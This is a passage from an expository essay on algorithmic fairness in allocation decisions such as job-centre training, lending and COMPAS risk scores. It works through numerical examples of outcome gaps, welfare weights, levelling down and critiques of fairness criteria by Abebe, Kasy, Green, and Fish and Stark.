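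Bian and colleagues prove that at most one policy satisfies both conditions. If none does, they consider the policies for which no alternative is fairer in decisions without being less fair in outcomes, or the reverse, and choose the one with the best average result. A common shortcut, minimizing a weighted sum of the two kinds of unfairness, can miss some of these policies, so their search avoids it. In one of their examples, three policies have unfairness in decisions and outcomes of (0, 0.70), (0.40, 0.66) and (1, 0.50). None is better than another on both counts, but no choice of weights would select the middle one.

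The method compares average results only after narrowing the options by fairness, and this can go badly wrong. When training reverses the gap, the method would choose the policy that trains two thirds of each group. If the centre had places for everyone, training them all would give rates of 25% and 30%, which is better for both women and men. Viviano and Bradic's frontier would then rule out training only two thirds.

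Bian and colleagues tested the method on records of 335 applicants to a North American entrepreneurship programme for students, which had room for 179. They judged results by the estimated share of applicants who would go on to work in start-ups, and the method did not lower this share much. Their measures of unfairness were average squared differences between women and men with the same features.

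| What the policy aims for | Average result | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair decisions | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both, then the best result | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The combined method's result was only 0.01 below the best, and its policy was much fairer. But the policy optimized only for fair decisions was fairer still on both measures, so the method, applied strictly, would have excluded the combined policy. The search allows a margin for estimation error, which has to be large with so few applicants, and this is probably why it kept the combined policy.

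Their other application used 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records. A policy with no unfairness in how it classified women and men as high-risk still had an outcome unfairness of 0.40, compared with 0.18 for the combined method and 1.14 for a policy that only maximized revenue. The records lack premiums, so the researchers generated them and made them depend partly on gender, which helped to create the gap.

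Much current work still optimizes outcomes with equal treatment as the only fairness requirement. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) extend that approach to more than two treatments in *FairITR*. They tested their method on data from 19,435 patients in a stroke trial with four combinations of aspirin and heparin, comparing patients from richer and poorer countries. Under a standard method, treatment shares differed between the two groups by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an estimated 37.6% of patients survived without dependency. FairITR cut the difference to 0.04, with an estimated 38.4% surviving without dependency. Making treatment more equal therefore did not worsen the average outcome, but neither measure shows whether patients in poorer countries recovered as often as the others.

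### Effects over time

A policy that narrows a gap this year can widen it later, because today's decisions change the records used for later ones. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their credit-score simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, a profit-maximizing lender lends only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80%.

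Demographic parity can make this lender approve more people in the group with lower scores. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying gains about 19 points on average, although the lender loses money on the loan. An applicant with a 50% chance loses 37.5 points on average. If the constraint makes the lender approve applicants with low enough scores, the group's average score falls, and its members will find the next loan harder to get. Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can cause such a decline where an unconstrained lender would not. The constraints have better effects if the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay, because the extra loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the lender estimated.

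*Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies the same concern to counterfactual fairness. It requires a person's *future* situation, after she has responded to a prediction, to be the same as it would have been in another group. Suppose a counterfactually fair score would lead Anna to work one more year whether she was a woman or a man. She would then have six years of work instead of five as a woman, and eight instead of seven as a man, so her two-year disadvantage would remain. To satisfy the lookahead version, the score must lead to a larger gain for her as a woman. The paper identifies conditions under which a predictor can do this, which include knowing how people respond to their scores. The centre would therefore need a model of Anna's response as well as the causal model of her career.

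Research on sequences of decisions often uses equal treatment as its criterion. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes the estimated effect of a patient's group from the patient's records at each step, before the algorithm makes its next decision. In data from a digital programme to reduce opioid misuse, this method made access to counselling fairer.

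Miriam Rateike, Isabel Valera and Patrick Forré (2023) start from the end instead, in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*. They choose a target for the long run and look for a fixed policy that leads there from any starting point. Suppose 5% of employed women and men lose their jobs each year, while 20% of unemployed women and 45% of unemployed men find work. In the long run, the unemployment rate is

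job loss / (job loss + job finding),

which gives 5/25 = 20% for women and 5/50 = 10% for men. A single large programme might bring women's rate down to 10%, but if the yearly rates stay the same, it will be back at 12.5% after one year and nearly 16% after three. To close the gap for good, a policy must raise unemployed women's yearly chance of finding work to 45%, or reduce their job losses.

This calculation assumes that the yearly rates stay constant under a given policy. If women in the programme take jobs that other women would have found, a larger programme will raise women's job-finding rate by less than a small trial suggests, and the gap will settle at a higher level than forecast.

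## What an outcome gap leaves out

An employment service that closes the gap between women's and men's long-term unemployment can still leave a lot of inequality in place. The gap is a difference between two averages, so it does not measure inequality among women or show whether the jobs they find pay less than men's. Abebe and Kasy made a similar criticism of fairness criteria, and part of it also applies to outcome gaps.

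### Merit and inequality within groups

Many fairness criteria compare people with the same *merit*, meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer. Abebe and Kasy object that these criteria accept any inequality that results from differences in merit, whatever caused those differences. They also object that the criteria consider only how the algorithm treats people, and so count favourable treatment as unfair even when it makes up for an earlier disadvantage. Their third objection is that the criteria ignore inequality within each group.

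The effect of better prediction on hiring illustrates the first objection. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group and 60% in another would be productive. An employer who knows only each applicant's group finds it profitable to hire everyone. Predictive parity fails, because 80% of the hires from one group are productive and only 60% from the other. With a perfect predictor, the employer hires only productive applicants. Predictive parity now holds, but the employment rates fall from 100% in both groups to 80% in one and 60% in the other.

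An outcome gap would reveal this change, but not the one in another of Abebe and Kasy's examples. Each person's outcome is her productivity, plus 1 if she gets the job. The groups are the same size, and the values in each cell are equally common. At first the employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1. Then a law requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by rejecting the less productive half of group 0.

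| | Outcomes in group 1 | Average | Outcomes in group 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2.25 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| After the law | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2.25 | 1, 3 | 2 |

The gap is 0.25 both times, though it changes direction. Nobody has gained, half of group 0 has lost, and the variance of outcomes across all workers has risen from about 1.2 to 1.6.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, turns the objection about merit into a theorem. Suppose productivity is 0 or 1 and the wage w lies in between. Let L be the average profit per applicant that an employer loses compared with one who could see everyone's productivity. Then the gap between the groups' true positive rates is at most

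L / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/P(A = 1, productive) + 1/P(A = 0, productive)).

If w is 0.5 and each group's productive members make up a quarter of all applicants, a loss of 0.01 means the gap is at most 16 percentage points. Kasy concludes that most fairness definitions encode the decision-maker's interests. In his illustration, a company passes over two Black employees because an algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that this is not discrimination because the algorithm maximizes profits as intended.

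The theorem covers only employers who predict almost perfectly. If an algorithm misjudged 36% of applicants, as the Swiss risk scores did with jobseekers, the formula would give a limit above 1 and rule nothing out. Kasy also makes an exception for demographic parity, which ignores merit.

The objection applies to some causal criteria more than others. At a job centre, counterfactual equalized odds replaces merit with need, which is a better reason to help someone than her value to an employer, but it does not take into account why she is in need. Counterfactual fairness does take into account how a person's group shaped her record. Kasy summarizes it as holding her other features constant, but that description fits an audit study better.

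### The weights inside a measure

Abebe and Kasy's first alternative is to estimate how an algorithm changes the whole distribution of outcomes. Let ν be any measure of welfare or inequality. For a small change in the allocation rule, and under unconfoundedness,

change in ν ≈ E[Δπ(X) × ω × (Y¹ − Y⁰)].

Here Δπ(X) is the change in the chance of the intervention for people with features X, and ω is the weight that ν gives to a small improvement in a person's outcome. If ν is the average outcome, ω is 1 for everyone. If ν is the variance, ω is about 2 × (Y − average), so helping someone below the average reduces inequality and helping someone above the average increases it.

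Let ν be the worse-off group's average minus the better-off group's. If the groups are equally large, ω is 2 for everyone in the worse-off group and −2 for everyone in the other. If women are the worse-off group, an extra €100 for the best-paid woman therefore narrows the gap as much as €100 for the poorest, and so does taking €100 from a poor man. By contrast, the welfare functions that Kitagawa and Tetenov use never give anyone a negative weight.

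Abebe and Kasy applied the approach to ProPublica's COMPAS records from Florida, with days in jail as the outcome. They estimated how a defendant's score affects jail time and compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one point. The other gives the top score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the bottom score to everyone else.

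| Scores | Reoffended, among Black / white defendants scored above 4 | Days in jail, Black | Days in jail, white | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 | 1.33 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 1.80 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 1.54 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. Abebe and Kasy write that inequality between and within the racial groups also rises at each step, but the table only partly supports this. The racial gap nearly doubles at the first step and then stays at about 23 days. The spread among all defendants hardly changes at first and then jumps. The middle half of defendants span 25 days under the actual scores and 60 days under perfect prediction.

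These estimates depend on unconfoundedness, which Abebe and Kasy call a strong assumption. The outcome also covers only defendants. Perfect prediction lengthens average jail time by 13 days, but the calculation leaves out any crimes this prevents and the people who would have been their victims.

### Difference or ratio

From the second row to the third, the difference in jail time barely changes while the ratio falls from 1.80 to 1.54. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy lowers women's long-term unemployment from 20% to 12% and men's from 10% to 5%. The difference falls from 10 points to 7, but the ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 2 to 2.4.

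A ratio also depends on whether one counts the bad outcome or the good one. In the same example, the share of women who avoid long-term unemployment rises from 89% to 93% of the share of men who do, so this ratio moves towards equality. The difference between the two groups' rates is the same size whichever outcome one counts. The choice matters legally because American practice often treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of discrimination.

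In the Swiss simulation with equal-opportunity scores and five times as many places, the difference fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, while the ratio fell only from 1.10 to 1.09. In the 100-place example, the difference also shrank, while the ratio stayed at 1.5. The difference is usually more useful to a service deciding where to put its places, because it can be converted into a number of people, whereas a ratio can grow simply because long-term unemployment has become rare.

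### Levelling down

Suppose 50% of women and 40% of men become long-term unemployed. The employment service could open a course that lowers these rates to 44% and 36%, which leaves a gap of 8 points. Or it could close a course that mostly men attend, which raises men's rate to 46% and leaves a gap of 4 points. Closing the course is better if we judge by the gap alone, although it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

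Bynum and colleagues try to exclude such cases by definition. In their framework, an intervention must reduce a disparity by improving outcomes for the disadvantaged groups. But their method minimizes the disparity itself, so it still needed a separate rule against harming any group.

That rule can be too strict when places are scarce. If a service moves a place from a man who would gain little to a woman who would gain a lot, men as a group are slightly worse off, but the woman benefits. Viviano and Bradic's frontier works better in both cases because it excludes closing the course but can still allow the transfer.

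### Which groups and which outcome

Zezulka and Genin concentrate on gender, although the gap between citizens and non-citizens in their Swiss records is four times as large. Combining characteristics can reveal gaps that neither shows alone. For example, if 30% of citizen women and non-citizen men become long-term unemployed, compared with 50% of non-citizen women and citizen men, and the four groups are equally large, then the rate is 40% for women, men, citizens and non-citizens alike. The gender and citizenship gaps are both zero, although the rates of some of the four groups differ by 20 percentage points.

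The choice of outcome matters as much. Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men find work, but the women earn €2,000 a month and the men €2,600. The employment gap is zero, while average pay, counting people without work as zero, is €1,200 for women and €1,560 for men. An employment service can cause such a result. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes an algorithm that matches jobseekers to vacancies so as to fill as many as possible. If the service also penalizes people who refuse an offer, jobseekers may end up in jobs below their qualifications, with lower wages and fading skills.

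An outcome gap also depends on who is counted in the population. Abebe and Kasy multiply an algorithm's estimated effect by the share of the population it decides about. If 4% of women and 4% of men are registered jobseekers, a policy that narrows the gap among them by 5 points narrows the gap among all adults by only 0.2 points. Women who care for relatives and never register would be counted only in the gap among all adults.

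Abebe and Kasy suggest reporting the effect at every percentile of the outcome as a default. This would show inequality that a comparison of averages hides, at least for outcomes such as income or days in jail. It adds little for a yes/no outcome, so a service that records only whether people become long-term unemployed would need more detailed data first.

### Who makes these choices

Abebe and Kasy's second alternative is to study who sets an algorithm's objective. They run their formula backwards and look for the weights that would make an existing rule the best one. If the intervention costs c, giving it to people with features x is optimal only if

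ω(x) > c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x],

and withholding it requires the opposite inequality. Say a training place costs €2,000 and raises later earnings by €4,000 for people with care duties and by €2,500 for others, but a centre trains only the others. This makes sense only if an extra euro for people without care duties is worth more than €0.80 to the centre, and one for people with care duties less than €0.50. Abebe and Kasy propose such weights as one measure of people's social power.

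The weights can be misleading if the decision-maker is wrong about the effects. An auditor could conclude that advocates of the Austrian plan placed a low value on people with poor prospects, when they may have underestimated how much the courses could help those people.

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that AI systems are usually controversial because of the objective someone chose for them, not because they fail to achieve it. Whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy has the power to choose that objective. Kasy wants the people these decisions affect to have a say.

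Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book on the subject, highlights two ways to organize this. In sortition, randomly chosen citizens deliberate as a jury does. In liquid democracy, people can vote on every question or lend their vote to someone else and take it back at any time. Autor adds that Kasy does not fully address whether his argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

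A job centre fits the argument only partly. It already answers to an elected government, and a simple risk score takes little computing power. But jobseekers rarely have a say in whether the service should aim for quick placement, good pay or a smaller gap. Zezulka and Genin call their approach "rather paternalistic" and think future work should consider what unemployed people want.

### Sorting people without creating jobs

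Suppose 100 people, half of them women, compete for 60 vacancies. An equal policy gets 30 women and 30 men into work and leaves 20 of each unemployed. Without more vacancies, reallocation can only change which 40 people are unemployed. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that labour market programmes improve people's skills or match them to jobs, and that policies to create jobs fall outside this approach.

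Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a broader version of this criticism. He distinguishes *formal equality*, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, from *substantive equality*, which is concerned with the social hierarchies that put people in unequal positions before that moment. Green follows the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who treats hierarchy as the core problem and material deprivation as its consequence. He recommends reducing both the disparities that feed into decisions and the harm to people who receive unfavorable decisions.

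This would also ease the conflict between fairness criteria, which shrinks as base rates converge and matters less if a bad score harms people less.

For a job centre, the first reform could mean affordable childcare, which should eventually narrow the gap in long-term unemployment. The second could mean higher benefits for people who stay out of work, which might leave the gap unchanged. An evaluation based on the gap would then show no improvement, even though long-term unemployment had become less damaging.

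Zezulka and Genin claim only that institutions are obliged to try in good faith to forecast how the relevant measures of inequality will change. They do not claim that any single measure is correct, or that there is a general way to weigh one against another. That is a reasonable position for a service that has to allocate its places next month and cannot build nurseries or create jobs. Narayanan (2025) is sceptical of the whole debate about fair algorithms, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* he also wants to assess harms where institutions use the systems. He thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

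The reply is weaker when the gap becomes a target. Kasy points out in *The Political Economy of AI* that an optimizing system ignores whatever nobody measures, and that this gets worse as the system gets better at optimizing. Similarly, when schools reward teachers for test results, teachers may teach to the test. A limited measure is therefore safer as a check on a policy chosen for other reasons than as the objective used to choose the policy.

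### Complaints that outcomes do not register

Some wrongs would remain even if everyone's outcome were equal. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, describe a hiring market in which a firm offers a candidate low pay because it expects other firms to do the same. No firm makes a better offer, so nothing disproves the expectation. This can happen even if the firm doesn't dislike the candidate and the candidate is as skilled as others. If every candidate gets the same low offer, the market passes group, individual and counterfactual fairness, and the outcome gap is zero.

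A measure of average welfare would at least record the low pay. But Fish and Stark also object to the relationship, in which one side can treat the other badly without consequences. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that the aim of equality is a community whose members relate to each other as equals. They offer a formal test only for blatant violations, because they do not think a formula can capture the whole idea.

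An outcome gap also leaves out the complaint that a policy is insulting. Under a Flemish-style policy, the Austrian model's women-only feature for care obligations might narrow the gender gap. But the state would be treating care as a woman's handicap, and a man raising children alone would get no extra help for the same obligations.

People can also object to a decision because nobody will give them a reason for it. If two caseworkers allocate places by mood, women and men may still find work at equal rates, but a jobseeker they turn away has nothing to contest. Kasy notes that a computer program makes it easier to find out what would have changed a decision, because anyone with access to the rule can change an entry and run it again. Anna could learn whether one more year of work would have changed her result. With a caseworker, she would have to trust his account of what he would have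 done.
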